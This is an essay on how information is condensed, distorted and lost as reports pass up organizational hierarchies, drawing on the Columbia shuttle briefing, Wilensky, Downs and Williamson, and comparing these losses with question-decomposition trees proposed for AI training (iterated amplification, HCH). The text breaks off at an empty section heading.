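# Information loss and distortion as reports move up organizational hierarchies

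## Reports up a hierarchy and answers up a decomposition tree

People at the top of a large organization seldom observe the facts they base their decisions on. They depend on upward reports, which are what subordinates tell a superior about facts the superior has not observed. Often the subordinates have not observed the facts either and rely on reports from people further down. A layer is a level that receives reports from below and passes a report up. Sociologists, economists and accident investigators have long studied how information disappears or changes between the lowest layer and the highest. Some artificial intelligence researchers have proposed a similar arrangement for answering hard questions, which splits each question among many workers, human or machine, who send back only short answers.

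### The Columbia damage report

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 is a useful first case because tapes, logs and e-mails preserve almost every step of one report. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. A NASA case study (2013) puts the piece at 21 to 27 inches long and its speed relative to the shuttle at more than 400 miles per hour. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the physical cause was a breach the foam had made in the heat protection on the wing's leading edge. Its August 2003 report reconstructs the days between the launch and the break-up.

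Engineers from NASA and two contractors, Boeing and United Space Alliance, formed a Debris Assessment Team to work out what damage the foam might have done. The original record, meaning the observations, data or documents behind the first report, consisted here of launch photography, estimates of the debris's path, and output from Crater, a computer tool that predicts how deep an object will penetrate the shuttle's heat tiles. The team wanted a picture of the wing after the strike but had none. Two days before the team reported, managers had stopped the effort to get images from the military.

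At 7:00 a.m. on 24 January the contractors' staff presented the findings to Don McCormack, manager of the Mission Evaluation Room, which handled engineering questions during the flight. So many engineers came that some of them stood in the hallway. The presenters had already cut the briefing to fit the schedule and it still took 40 minutes. They went through five damage scenarios, each with its own estimate of the debris's size and point of impact, and a sixth was not yet ready. Their conclusion was that the analysis did not show a danger to the flight. They attached large reservations to it. Nobody knew with any confidence where the foam had struck, and they were applying Crater to a piece of debris 400 times larger than the standard one in Boeing's database. (At the time they believed the factor was 640.)

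An hour later McCormack summarized this, without the charts, for the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight and was chaired by Linda Ham. By the board's account, the 40 minutes became a three-minute topic. McCormack told the managers that one case remained to run, that significant tile damage was possible, and that the thermal analysis did not point to a burn-through. He also said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris, where it hit and at what angle. He described Crater as the engineers' official tool but did not mention how far outside its data they were using it.

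Some participants on the telephone could not hear part of the discussion, so Ham repeated the conclusion that there would be no burn-through and therefore no safety-of-flight issue. She called it "more of a turnaround issue", meaning repairs between flights, and did not mention the uncertainty. A Mission Evaluation Room log entry at 8:59 gave the "bottom line" as no apparent safety issue and probable tile repairs. The official minutes, which Ham signed, do not mention the foam strike.

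Neither the engineers nor their managers knew that the wing had a hole in it. The engineers themselves had found no safety-of-flight issue, and their briefing dealt mostly with tiles and much less with the reinforced carbon panels of the leading edge, where the breach was. The reasons for distrusting this answer were lost on the way up. Engineers who attended the 7:00 briefing believed that management had fixed on the answer and paid little attention to the doubts. Ham might have asked for pictures if she had heard about the factor of 400, but she had stopped the earlier request herself, and according to notes that the board obtained, she thought nothing could be done about damage even if images revealed it. In a passage that the web post *PowerPoint* reproduces, the board generalized from the engineers' slides that explanations and supporting information drop out as a report passes from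 analysts to middle managers to leaders.

### Why organizations pass summaries, and what can go wrong

The foam was one topic among several that morning, and no chair can sit through every briefing in full, so cutting 40 minutes to three was not in itself improper. The economist and organization theorist Herbert Simon gave the general reason in a 1971 essay, excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015): "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." *Attention and Organizations*, a chapter by Jonaityte and Warglien, opens with a longer version of the quotation, which adds that somebody must then allocate the attention among too many competing sources.

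Suppose a director has ten managers, each manager has ten supervisors, and each supervisor has ten field staff. Each of the 1,000 field staff writes ten pages a week, and nobody can read more than 100 pages a week. A supervisor can read everything from his own staff, but has to condense those 100 pages into ten before passing them on, and a manager has to do the same with the supervisors' reports. The director receives 100 pages condensed from the original 10,000, so 99 percent of the text is lost even though everyone reads as much as they can.

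Condensation is the shortening of a report before it goes up, with or without intent to mislead. No sizable organization can do without it. In *Organizational Information Systems*, a review of research on how organizations handle messages, Huber (1982) counts summarizing among the processes that make an organization more efficient, along with routing, which spares most units from seeing most messages. He distinguishes these from delay and modification, which arise because each unit has some discretion over the messages it handles.

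When tracing a report upward, it is useful to distinguish omission, change of content and delay. All three affected the Columbia report. The day before the briefing, the Debris Assessment Team discussed adding a slide about its wish for images of the wing, then left it out. With an omission like this, the superior gets nothing on the point and has no sign that anything is missing. Change of content is harder to spot. The engineers had found that their analysis, within its limits, did not show a danger. In Ham's restatement, McCormack "doesn't believe that there is any burn-through". The wording is similar, but the restatement turns a lack of evidence for danger into a belief that there is none.

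The delay mattered less. Although McCormack had mentioned the unfinished case, he later thought that Ham might have taken the analysis to be complete. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer on the team, sent an e-mail about the last case on the evening of Sunday 26 January, and McCormack corrected the matter with Ham at the next management meeting, on the 27th. The delay did no harm because the last case agreed with the others. Had it come out differently, the managers would have been misinformed for three of the mission's last eight days. Still, Huber is right that delay often helps an organization, because people put off unimportant messages to deal with urgent ones first.

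The same change to a report can have different motives. Shading means changing or withholding content because the reporter gains from the receiver's believing something else. A plant manager who leaves a machine fault out of his monthly report because the page is full has condensed. If he leaves it out because his bonus depends on the plant's record, he has shaded, though his superior reads the same page. A reporter can also do both at once, since a summary has to leave most things out and he can choose to omit what he wants to hide. Huber similarly writes that modifications may be conscious or unconscious, well-intended or malicious.

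The missing slide shows how hard it can be to tell in practice. The team had no obvious reason to want managers to believe that pictures were unnecessary. But its members had just learned that they would not get the pictures, and they could not show the "mandatory" need that management demanded. Rocha had written an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it. He told the board this was because he did not want to jump the chain of command. Whether this was deference or self-protection, the effect on what Ham knew was the same.

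The distinction between condensation and deliberate distortion matters mainly because they require different remedies. Longer reports and better summaries help against condensation but do little against a reporter who wants to mislead the reader. Theories of information loss also emphasize different causes. The sociologist Harold Wilensky blamed hierarchy, specialization and centralization. James March and Herbert Simon described "uncertainty absorption", which can occur without any bad motive when a layer of the organization passes on its conclusion without the evidence and doubts behind it.

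### Questions that split into questions

A decomposition tree splits a question into subquestions, splits those again, and combines the answers on the way back up. Each node is one worker, human or model, that answers one question from the answers to its subquestions. The bottom nodes have no subquestions and look at the original record instead. The example below adapts one from *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) about comparing two designs for a public transit system. The tunnel, the surface line and all the figures are invented.

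```
Which transit design is better, A or B?
├─ Which design serves riders better?
├─ Which design costs less?
│  ├─ What would A, a tunnel, cost to build?
│  │  └─ What did comparable tunnels cost?
│  └─ What would B, a surface line, cost to build?
└─ What could go wrong with each design?
```

The lowest node on the tunnel branch finds the records of three tunnels, which cost $1.0 billion, $1.2 billion and $2.9 billion. The third flooded during construction. Asked about cost, the node answers "about $1.7 billion on average". The node above it writes that A would cost about $1.7 billion. The cost node compares this with $1.9 billion for B and answers that A is cheaper by about $200 million. At the top, the person choosing between the designs reads one line in favor of the tunnel. Every answer is correct and none was meant to mislead, but the lowest node's answer leaves out the flood and the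 fact that one of the three tunnels cost more than twice as much as either of the others. The node asked what could go wrong could have used the information about the flood, but it did not open the tunnel records.

Iterated amplification is a method for training a model using such trees. A human expert, H, receives a question and thinks of subquestions that would help. Copies of the current model, X, answer the subquestions, and H uses their answers to answer the original question. The developers then train X to produce that answer on its own, and repeat the procedure with the improved X. At the start X answers at random, so H effectively works alone. Later H can hand over harder subquestions. H with several copies of X should always do somewhat better than X by itself, so X still has something to learn. Christiano and colleagues proposed this method for tasks too large for one person to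 perform or judge, where no outside measure of a good answer exists. If it all works, they write, the final model approximates "an exponentially large team of copies of H". *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the term imitative amplification for the version in which the model learns by imitating the human-plus-model team.

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealized tree that involves no training. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (2016) asks the reader to imagine Hugh, a man with a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Nobody could build this, but Christiano also describes versions that could exist, such as one in which a prediction algorithm guesses what a human would say after consulting the algorithm's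 own predictions. He offered HCH as the best way he then knew to state precisely what "a human's enlightened judgment" might mean, and added that it had plenty of problems. Pace, in an explanatory entry of the same title, notes that the idea belongs to the discussion of iterated amplification.

### What the two structures share

In both structures, the person at the top relies on text written by someone who read text written by someone else. Ham did not see the Crater results, and the person choosing a transit design does not see the tunnel records. This is partly deliberate in amplification, because Christiano and colleagues want to handle material too long for the human to read, such as a hundred-page design document. H looks at small parts as needed, and the researchers hope the questions break down until each one depends only on isolated facts. The method therefore starts from the scarcity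 of attention that Simon described.

They themselves write that coordinating several copies of X is analogous to organizing a team of people to outperform individuals, and they count the success of human organizations in many fields as support for their key assumption. That seems fair, but if this success is evidence that decomposition can work, then the ways organizations lose information are evidence about how it might fail, which they don't discuss.

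Their experiments can't settle the matter. They used five toy tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a graph of 64 points, and a fixed algorithm split up the questions in place of a human. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments give no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. Two details are still suggestive. Accuracy was slightly lower for questions one level deeper, because a right answer there required several right answers from the level below. The algorithm could also return a question mark when the answers it received were inconsistent or inconclusive. This let a node pass doubt upward, but only as a single symbol without the reasons, which is a little less than McCormack told Ham in his sentence about uncertainty.

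The comparison is limited because iterated amplification uses the tree only to produce training examples. The trained model may solve the problem differently, perhaps by considering it as a whole, without passing written answers between layers. Findings about reports are therefore relevant to the answers the model learns from, and to any system that still runs the tree to answer questions. They are less directly relevant to what happens inside a trained model.

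The people in a hierarchy also differ from the nodes in a tree. Rocha and McCormack had careers at NASA and superiors whose opinions of them mattered. Christiano and colleagues expect no trouble from incentives or office politics among copies of X, since training gives the copies no task except the question in front of them. Every node in HCH is Hugh, so the nodes don't differ in training and experience as the layers of an organization do. It is also easier to ask again in a tree made of models, where H can put the same question to a fresh copy with only more computation. For Ham, going back to the evidence would have meant another long briefing and taking a roomful of engineers away from their work. Whether a finding about NASA managers holds for copies of a model depends on which of these differences, if any, caused the loss.

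## Wilensky on hierarchy, specialization and centralization

In *Organizational Intelligence* (1967), Wilensky set out his theory of how organizational structure causes information loss, with cases from international relations, politics, welfare and industry. He used "intelligence" to mean gathering, processing, interpreting and communicating the technical and political information that an organization's leaders need for decisions. Union economists, company auditors, lobbyists and CIA analysts all do this work.

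He also limited what counts as an intelligence failure. If the relevant message was nowhere in the system, or the intended receiver could not act on it, the decision may have been bad but the intelligence did not fail. Intelligence fails, in his sense, when someone translates, condenses or blocks a message on its way up, or when the receiver rejects it because it contradicts what he already believes, because he distrusts the channel, or because it arrived among many others. The test can give different answers on different points in the same report. In the Columbia case, intelligence did not fail on the hole in the wing, because nobody knew about it, but it did fail on the engineers' doubts about Crater, because Ham could have acted on them.

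### Hierarchy

Superiors award status, power and promotion on the basis of information, much of which comes from the people they are judging. Wilensky thought this gave subordinates an obvious motive to make the information look good. They also have the opportunity, because they often know things that nobody above them can check. Wilensky cites observers of factory work who found that machinists invented better cutting tools than the prescribed ones and hid them, which gave the men more control over their pace. Local plant managers also know far better than headquarters how much their plants can produce.

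Superiors also have a motive for not listening, and may prefer not to hear about problems that their subordinates would prefer to hide. Wilensky thought the common belief that staff experts should be "on tap, not on top" protected line managers' authority by keeping the experts' status low. The experts he studied were convinced that they were used mainly to justify policies their employers had already chosen. He thought they exaggerated, since facts do influence decisions when a problem is technical enough.

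Wilensky expected the greatest losses in organizations that have many ranks and make a show of rank. Where the hierarchy is tall and narrows sharply, few people can hope to be promoted. Some at the bottom serve out their time and never learn anything worth reporting. In the middle, people who are no longer being promoted form cliques that withhold information to prevent change or because they resent more ambitious colleagues. The ambitious share information among themselves and tell their superiors only what helps their own careers.

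Organizations can't simply drop their ranks. A blog post, *wilensky on organizational intelligence* (2010), lists the reasons Wilensky's book gives for doubting any single-minded reform, including that organizations need hierarchy to motivate and control personnel. But the rewards that motivate people also affect what they report. For example, the hope of promotion makes a plant manager run his plant well, but it also makes him careful about what he reports.

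For intelligence purposes, Wilensky preferred a flat hierarchy with a bulge in the middle. Information travels faster and more accurately when there are few ranks. The bulge would consist of specialists who have information and potential managers with a reason to acquire it. He saw the armed forces of his day moving from a pyramid toward this diamond shape. But in the earlier example of the director with 1,000 field staff, removing the supervisors would mean that each manager got 1,000 pages a week from 100 field staff and could still read only 100. The extra specialists could do the reading for the manager, but they would then be, in effect, another layer. Wilensky accepted that flattening reaches its limit when it sacrifices too much efficiency, coordination and control.

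### Specialization

Wilensky wrote that specialization "may be more powerful than hierarchy" as a source of blocked and distorted information. Departments compete, and their members, loyal to their own department, keep secret what might advance the others' interests. But the main problem, which he called parochialism, can arise without rivalry. A specialist who works far from the people who will use his report doesn't know what they need, and produces material that is misleading or irrelevant for their purposes.

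Organizations specialize because nobody can master a large body of knowledge without dividing it up, but high policy requires interpretation across the divisions. Rivalry can even help with this, because competing departments will present opposing cases and, if their reports reach the top, the executive will see what he is choosing between. Wilensky considered Franklin D. Roosevelt a master of stimulating such competition. The benefit disappears if the departments have to agree in committee first. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Richard Betts (1978) was less hopeful about competition. He argued that when data are imperfect and time is short, it strengthens wrong arguments as well as right ones, and that a leader who is not an expert has trouble judging between experts who disagree.

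Wilensky's ranking of the two causes is a guess, which he hedges with "may". He had no measure of either, and they tend to occur together in his cases. Before the Japanese surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Far Eastern specialists in Washington could not get their accurate judgments heard, partly because they held subordinate positions and partly because others thought them too immersed in "the Oriental point of view". We cannot tell from this case how much was due to rank and how much to specialty. The generalization Wilensky considered firmest covers both causes. Distortion and the chance of failure increase with the number of ranks and units that take part in a decision.

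### Centralization

An organization that keeps its intelligence at the top relies on a few overloaded officials who are far from events and have too little accurate information. Spreading the work among subordinate units involves too many specialists, who compete, delay decisions while they warily consult one another, and distort what they pass up. Coordination requires some centralization, so every organization must accept some mixture of these problems.

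Pearl Harbor had become the standard argument for centralizing intelligence. Code analysts had supplied urgent warnings about Japan's intentions, but nobody passed them on to the commanders. One common explanation was the lack of a central intelligence organization. Roberta Wohlstetter, in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), which Wilensky considered by far the most painstaking study of an intelligence failure, described information scattered across several agencies. Ordinary bureaucratic barriers slowed some of it, security rules kept some from circulating, and some went unnoticed among signals that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia.

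Wilensky pointed out that the United States had created its central agency, yet 25 years after Pearl Harbor, misleading pictures of Cuba, the Dominican Republic and Vietnam had led two presidents into disastrous adventures. He thought central agencies also brought a danger of their own, because they tend to produce agreed estimates, which can hide strong disagreement and don't show how much weight each opinion had. Dissenting footnotes help a little, but they too are negotiated. A single confident judgment then makes leaders feel safer than they should. Wilensky's example was the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in April 1961.

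Better evidence for this danger comes from the months before the missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Amy Zegart, in an essay for the Hoover Institution (2012), examined the four joint estimates on Cuba that American intelligence had issued since January. All four played down the chance of a Soviet offensive base. The last appeared on 19 September. By then, about 70 ships had delivered weapons and construction equipment since mid-July, and missiles had begun to arrive earlier in September. The estimate put Soviet military personnel on the island at about 4,000, but the actual number was 41,900.

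The agencies had to reach consensus on each estimate, which Zegart argues made it much easier to repeat the last one than to change it. None of the four estimates contains a dissent, even though John McCone, the director of the CIA, had been telling Kennedy's advisers since August that he suspected missiles. He had no evidence, and the estimates did not include hypotheses without it.

Specialization added to the problem. CIA analysts had to send any report that a photograph could verify to a separate photographic center, and had no systematic way to learn what happened to the request. Many understood the rule as a ban on publishing unverified reports. As a result, the president's daily intelligence summary contained nothing about a possible offensive buildup before photographs showed the missile sites on 14 October. Zegart calls her evidence preliminary, but it suggests that an organization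 can suffer from scattered intelligence collection and forced agreement at the same time.

The most useful comparison Wilensky reports on centralization is a study of accounting departments in seven companies with several plants each. The arrangement that worked best was to station accountants in the plants under the factory manager, while the central accounting department kept control of their promotion. Because they were close to the work, the accountants could get at the source documents and knew how reliable they were. Plant managers also had more confidence in the figures. Because the accountants' careers depended on headquarters, they had some support in applying its standards. Seven companies are not many, but the study did not start from a disaster, and it shows that an organization can decentralize location, authority and loyalty separately.

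### Facts, secrecy and short predictions

Wilensky also blamed leaders' doctrines about what intelligence is. One is that intelligence consists of facts, although leaders also need a judgment of what those facts show. Leaders who ask only for facts tend to separate collection from interpretation and exclude experts from policy discussions. They attract either collectors suspicious of generalization or conformists who will support whatever the leaders already think.

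Another doctrine is the demand for quick, direct predictions. Analysts hedge because the future is uncertain. In Wilensky's invented example, an analyst sees "a serious possibility" of Chinese intervention but also "some grounds for optimism". Leaders treat the hedging and frequent mistakes as proof that research is useless, and after enough false alarms they discount every warning.

When work is secret, fewer intelligent people read it, and nobody distributes or indexes it properly. Secrecy also leads agencies to prefer compliant recruits who are considered unlikely to leak, and encourages leaders to think that secret sources are inherently better, though Wilensky held that the most reliable sources are open and that the best data are usually the other side's actions.

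Betts gives examples from the 1970s that bear on two of these doctrines. A Senate committee deplored officials' habit of looking at the latest raw data instead of refined analysis, which contributed to an intelligence failure over Cyprus in 1974. Before the October 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbors, officials made the opposite mistake. They disregarded warning signs because these contradicted finished analysis that minimized the chance of war. Evaluated facts are therefore no safer than raw ones when the evaluation is wrong. The same war also shows how warnings come to be discounted. Israel's chief of staff, Elazar, had wrongly warned of an attack in May 1973, so when he was right in October, he lacked the credibility to argue against his intelligence officers.

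### Urgency and the two Cuban crises

Wilensky hypothesized that hasty decisions may on average be better than leisurely ones. A costly, risky or novel decision brings in advice from every specialized unit at every level, giving each a chance to delay or distort information. If the decision is also urgent, leaders go outside the usual channels and talk directly to people with broad judgment. He concluded that only decisions that are both big and very urgent are likely to get high-quality intelligence, and added that the effect may weaken once crises become routine. Betts quotes a related passage from the book, which says that "time subverts intelligence" in practically every organization not devoted to scholarship. In the long run, concern for authority, departmental rivalry and established doctrine will prevail.

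Wilensky relies mainly on a comparison of two episodes under President Kennedy. Planning for the Bay of Pigs invasion began under Kennedy's predecessor and took a long time. Rank shaped the discussion, and the planners seriously explored few alternatives. In the Cuban missile crisis, rank and seniority mattered little, and Kennedy's advisers examined a wide range of options in depth. Wilensky also cites President Truman's quick decision to intervene in Korea in 1950, which had the modest aim of restoring the previous situation. Slower decisions later expanded that aim to a unified noncommunist Korea, which provoked China to enter the war.

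The Cuban comparison is weak evidence for urgency. Kennedy made both decisions, eighteen months apart, and replaced his CIA director after the first. His distrust of official advice could explain the open discussion just as well as the shortage of time could. More time also seems to have helped within the crisis itself. According to Zegart, transcripts of the secret meetings show that if Kennedy had decided on the first day instead of the seventh, the United States would have launched an air strike that could well have led to nuclear war. So if anything in the process made the decision better, the relaxed attitude to rank probably helped more than haste.

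Judging the process by its result is also risky. On 27 October a Soviet submarine captain ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him to wait. If Arkhipov had failed, the crisis could have ended in nuclear war, and historians would be faulting the same meetings. Wilensky's argument does fit the months before the crisis fairly well, since the mistaken estimates came from a slow routine involving many agencies and stages of review.

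### How well the cases support the theory

Wilensky chose most of his political cases after the outcome was known, and he had no comparison group for them. The Pearl Harbor warnings had to pass through many ranks and units, but without knowing how many accurate warnings got through equally complicated organizations, one can't tell whether the complexity caused the failure. Successful warnings are also hard to count. Betts cites Avi Shlaim's point that if analysts predict an attack and the enemy calls it off because he has lost surprise, the prediction looks false. Wilensky himself wrote that finding out whether a good reporter with open sources does better than a secret agent would require comparing good and bad estimates from large numbers of reporters and agents.

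Wilensky's definition of failure also raises a problem of hindsight, because it depends on recognizing the relevant message. In *Cuba and Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1965) compared what preceded the two crises and likened people who look back on such events to someone who starts a detective story on the last page. Before the missile crisis, the CIA received 3,500 reports from agents and refugees who claimed to have seen Soviet missiles in Cuba. A presidential advisory board later counted 35 that pointed to the real deployment. McCone counted eight, and Sherman Kent, the head of the estimates office, thought that at most three should have caught anyone's attention.

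Zegart replies that focusing on misleading signals has distracted people from organizations. In the weeks before the attacks of 11 September 2001, three FBI field offices each found an important lead, but none of the agents knew about the others. The leads got lost after people had noticed them. This supports Wilensky's point about divided units, though the case was again chosen because it ended badly.

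Betts agreed with Wilensky that reorganization can't prevent intelligence failures, but he attributed major failures primarily to the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. If he is right, shortening the chain of reports would do little good. Betts lists reforms proposed for Israeli intelligence after the 1973 war, including a special adviser to the prime minister and more independence for civilian intelligence. The United States had counterparts to these, yet its intelligence also failed in 1973. This evidence covers only two countries and one war, but it comes closer to a comparison than most of this literature does.

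The disagreement is partly one of emphasis. Wilensky granted in the 1967 book that "the basic sources of distortion remain in some degree" even when reorganization goes as far as it can. He also wrote that what matters in an urgent decision is what the top executive already has in mind when he enters the room. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) discusses two propositions drawn from Betts: that accurate signals are always in the pipeline before a significant failure, and that such failures are inevitable. If the first is true, Wilensky's requirement that the message be somewhere in the system rules out very little.

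Research on business firms has come close to directly testing Wilensky's structural claim about ranks. Economists had argued that middle managers in taller hierarchies pass more suggestions upward, so that the firm does not miss good ones. Psychologists expected fewer, because managers under more ranks fear evaluation and feel they have little control. Field data and experiments have since supported both effects, each under different conditions. These findings qualify Wilensky's rule but do not refute it, because he was concerned with the accuracy of reports, while the research counted the suggestions managers sent up. His suspicion that specialization does more harm than hierarchy and his hypothesis about urgency still rest on cases like the ones above.

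## What is lost when every layer condenses

Many of the people in Wilensky's cases had a rank to protect or a rival department to beat. But even when everyone reports honestly and wants the organization's leaders to decide well, reports have to get shorter on the way up, and shortening alone can give those leaders a wrong picture.

### Uncertainty absorption

March and Simon introduced the term "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations* (1958) for passing on inferences instead of the evidence behind them. A geologist studies drill cores and reports that there is oil. A credit officer reads a borrower's accounts and writes "good risk". The next reader receives what sounds like a fact, even if the evidence was thin or contradictory and the writer had serious doubts.

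The reader usually can't check the conclusion, since he would need the drill cores and the training to interpret them. March and Simon argued that he has to rely on his confidence in the reporter and, if he accepts the report at all, must accept it more or less as it stands. This gives the person who absorbs the uncertainty influence over the decision, whatever his rank. Suppose a bank's lending committee is willing to accept a 5 percent chance of default, and the credit officer writes "good risk" whenever he puts the chance below 8 percent. The committee will then unknowingly approve loans with a 7 percent chance of default. In practice, the officer's cut-off has replaced the committee's as the bank's policy on risk, though he may not intend this or even know the committee's figure. Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999), a short note on information networks, takes a similar point from the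 political scientists Keohane and Nye. When there is more information than people can attend to, those who can pick out the valuable part gain power.

Uncertainty absorption is also useful. If the purchasing, production and sales departments each interpreted the market data, they might plan for three different volumes. With one official forecast, they at least plan for the same volume, even if the forecast is somewhat wrong. The danger is greater when someone higher up combines several conclusions, because doubts that were each small enough to leave out can add up to a large one.

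Suppose eight inspectors each examine a different part of a machine before it starts up. Each of them sees a 10 percent chance of a serious fault in his part. The chances are independent, meaning that a fault in one part makes a fault in another neither more nor less likely. Ten percent is low, so each inspector reports "expected to be sound", and their manager writes that all eight parts are expected to be sound. But the machine is free of serious faults only if every part is, and the chance of that is 0.9 multiplied by itself eight times, or about 43 percent. The chance of at least one serious fault is therefore

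```
1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 0.57
```

Each inspector judged his own part correctly, but there is a 57 percent chance that the machine has at least one serious fault. Nobody at the top could work this out from the reports, because the inspectors would have written the same words if each had seen only a 1 percent chance of a fault. The chance of at least one fault would then have been about 8 percent.

Adding "10 percent chance of a fault" to each report would take only a few words and would let the manager calculate the chance of a faulty machine, provided he also knew whether the faults were independent. If all eight inspectors were worried about the same doubtful batch of steel, so that either every part had the fault or none did, that chance would be only 10 percent. An inspector who sees one part can't be expected to know this. He may not even know that the other seven have doubts, and if he doesn't,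 he has little reason to think his own are worth mentioning.

An author can also lose information when condensing his own work. The economist Anthony Downs had written an analysis of bureaucracy about 180,000 words long when he had to summarize it in 3,300 for the American Economic Association. In the summary, *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) says that explaining the model took up about 1,800 words, which left 1,500 for its applications, less than 1 percent of the original length. He used them to list his main hypotheses, which he warned readers were "denuded of all explanatory material". Readers of the list learn what Downs concluded but can't tell which conclusions he had argued well and which were closer to guesses.

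### Losses that multiply

One hypothesis on the list is that officials inevitably distort what they relay, and that under many common conditions the distortions accumulate as the number of levels rises, instead of correcting one another. Downs (1967), in *Inside Bureaucracy*, put the part of this that comes from screening into simple arithmetic. Each official passes on a fraction of what he receives. If the fraction is one half, six handovers leave

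```
(1/2)^6 = 1/64
```

of the original material, or about 1.6 percent. The earlier example of the director with 1,000 field staff works in the same way, with a fraction of one tenth and two rounds of condensation.

The result depends heavily on the fraction. If each official passed on nine tenths, six handovers would leave 53 percent. But according to the Nautilus Institute note, Downs's book also states that the longer the average message, the fewer people an official can effectively hear from. A manager who wants fuller reports must therefore have fewer subordinates, which means more layers for an organization of the same size. For example, an organization with 100 workers needs three levels, counting the workers, if each manager has ten subordinates, but four if each has five, which adds a handover.

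Gordon Tullock, an economist who had spent nine years in the US Foreign Service, was concerned with errors as well as omissions. In *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), he described "whispering down the lane". In a passage quoted by Econlib, he says that the amount of error "would increase exponentially" with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message. This can't be literally true of the share of a message that is wrong, because that share can't exceed 100 percent. Suppose each handover garbles 5 percent of what is still correct. The wrong share is then 5 percent after one handover, just under 10 percent after two and about 40 percent after ten. The correct share shrinks exponentially, so each handover adds less error than the one before. Error would grow faster only if mistakes caused further mistakes, as when a clerk sees one wrong date and changes three correct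 ones to match it.

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used the same multiplication to explain why firms don't grow without limit. In his model, α is the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. A firm with n levels has n − 1 links between the top and the workers. If α is the same at every link, the workers carry out α^(n−1) of what the top intends, and the rest, 1 − α^(n−1), is the "control loss". *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) gives an example with unequal links, where one transmits 90 percent of instructions correctly and the other 95 percent, so 85.5 percent get through both.

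Williamson then asked how many levels would earn the firm the most. If we measure output so that a fully effective worker produces one unit, his formula is

```
net revenue = (P − r)(αs)^(n−1) − w·s^n / (s − β)
```

Here P is the price of a unit, r is the non-wage cost of making it, s is the number of subordinates per manager, w is a production worker's wage, and β is the factor by which pay rises from one level to the next. Each new level multiplies payroll by s but output only by αs. Since α is less than 1, payroll eventually overtakes revenue, so there is a best number of levels, and the firm should stop growing there.

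But the formula is little help in deciding how large the firm should be unless we know α quite accurately. Suppose each unit brings in three times a worker's wage after other costs, every manager has five subordinates, and pay rises by half at each level. The best whole number of levels is then as follows.

| α | Best number of levels | Production workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 125 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 15,625 |
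| 0.95 | 15 | about 6.1 billion |

The third firm would employ about three quarters of the world's population. No firm comes close to that size, so if α were around 0.95, something other than communication would have to explain why firms stay as small as they do.

The formula also describes communication down the hierarchy rather than up it, because α concerns whether subordinates carry out what their superiors want. Williamson's prose covers both directions. He wrote that a new level puts the top executive further from the basic facts, because they must pass through one more person to reach him. If he was already fully occupied, he can take in news from the new units only by giving up detail about the old ones, so he "trades off breadth for depth". His instructions then become less detailed too, and they pass through the extra person on the way down. Williamson thought this would happen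 even if subordinates wanted exactly what their superiors wanted. His evidence that messages change as they pass along a chain came from psychological experiments on retelling.

Econlib's *Bureaucratic Information Gathering* uses Downs's term "authority leakage" for orders that get lost on the way down and "information leakage" for facts that get lost on the way up. Williamson's α combines the two, so even an accurate measurement of it would not show how much a report loses at each layer. A firm might have a low α because its top managers are badly informed and give poor instructions, or because they give good instructions that the workers ignore.

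### The data processing inequality

Information theory has a theorem that doesn't depend on an assumed fraction. Let X be whatever the top needs to know about, Y1 the first report on it, and Y2 a second report that someone writes using only the first. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average amount, in bits, by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. The data processing inequality states that

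```
I(X;Y2) ≤ I(X;Y1)
```

Rewriting a report can make it clearer, but it can't restore information that the first writer left out. If inspectors write "expected to be sound" for both a 1 percent and a 10 percent chance of a fault, the people above them can't tell from those words which chance they meant.

The theorem requires Y2 to depend on X only through Y1, and in organizations this condition often fails. In 1980 the economists Marris and Mueller published a model in which monitoring could offset errors, so that a firm could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject it, arguing that no monitoring can make a copy more faithful than its original. This objection is fair if the manager has only the report to go on. But a manager who also has the sales figures may notice that a plant must have produced more than it reported, and have the number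 corrected. His own report then draws on two sources and can contain more information about the plant than the one he received.

The theorem also implies less than the models do. Because its sign is "less than or equal to", it allows every layer to pass on a shorter report without loss. Suppose a factory tests 10,000 parts from a production run to estimate the run's failure rate. If the parts fail independently and at the same rate, the count of failures contains all the information in the test records about that rate. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. The foreman can report "37 failures in 10,000" and leave out the individual results without losing anything the estimate needs. Measured in pages, as in Downs's arithmetic, this report would lose almost the whole record.

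Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the question it is used to answer. If a machine went out of adjustment on Thursday and most of the failures came from that afternoon, the failure count would still be correct, but nobody reading it would know to check the machine. The average cost of the three tunnels in the transit example had the same weakness.

Bits also don't measure importance. A report can keep nearly all the information about a hundred matters but lose the one piece that would have changed the decision, or it can keep very little and still be enough. Suppose the person deciding whether to start the machine would accept up to a 20 percent risk of a serious fault. He needs to know only whether the risk exceeds that. If the inspectors had given their figures to someone who calculated the 57 percent and sent up the single word "stop", he would have received less text than the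 manager's favorable sentence and made a better decision. The trouble in the example came from reducing each figure to a verdict before combining the figures.

The 1/64 figure therefore estimates how much the text shrinks, and I would not treat it as an estimate of how badly informed the people at the top are. A competent organization tries to drop only the text it can do without. How well organizations do this is an empirical question that the arithmetic doesn't settle.

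### How the models hold up

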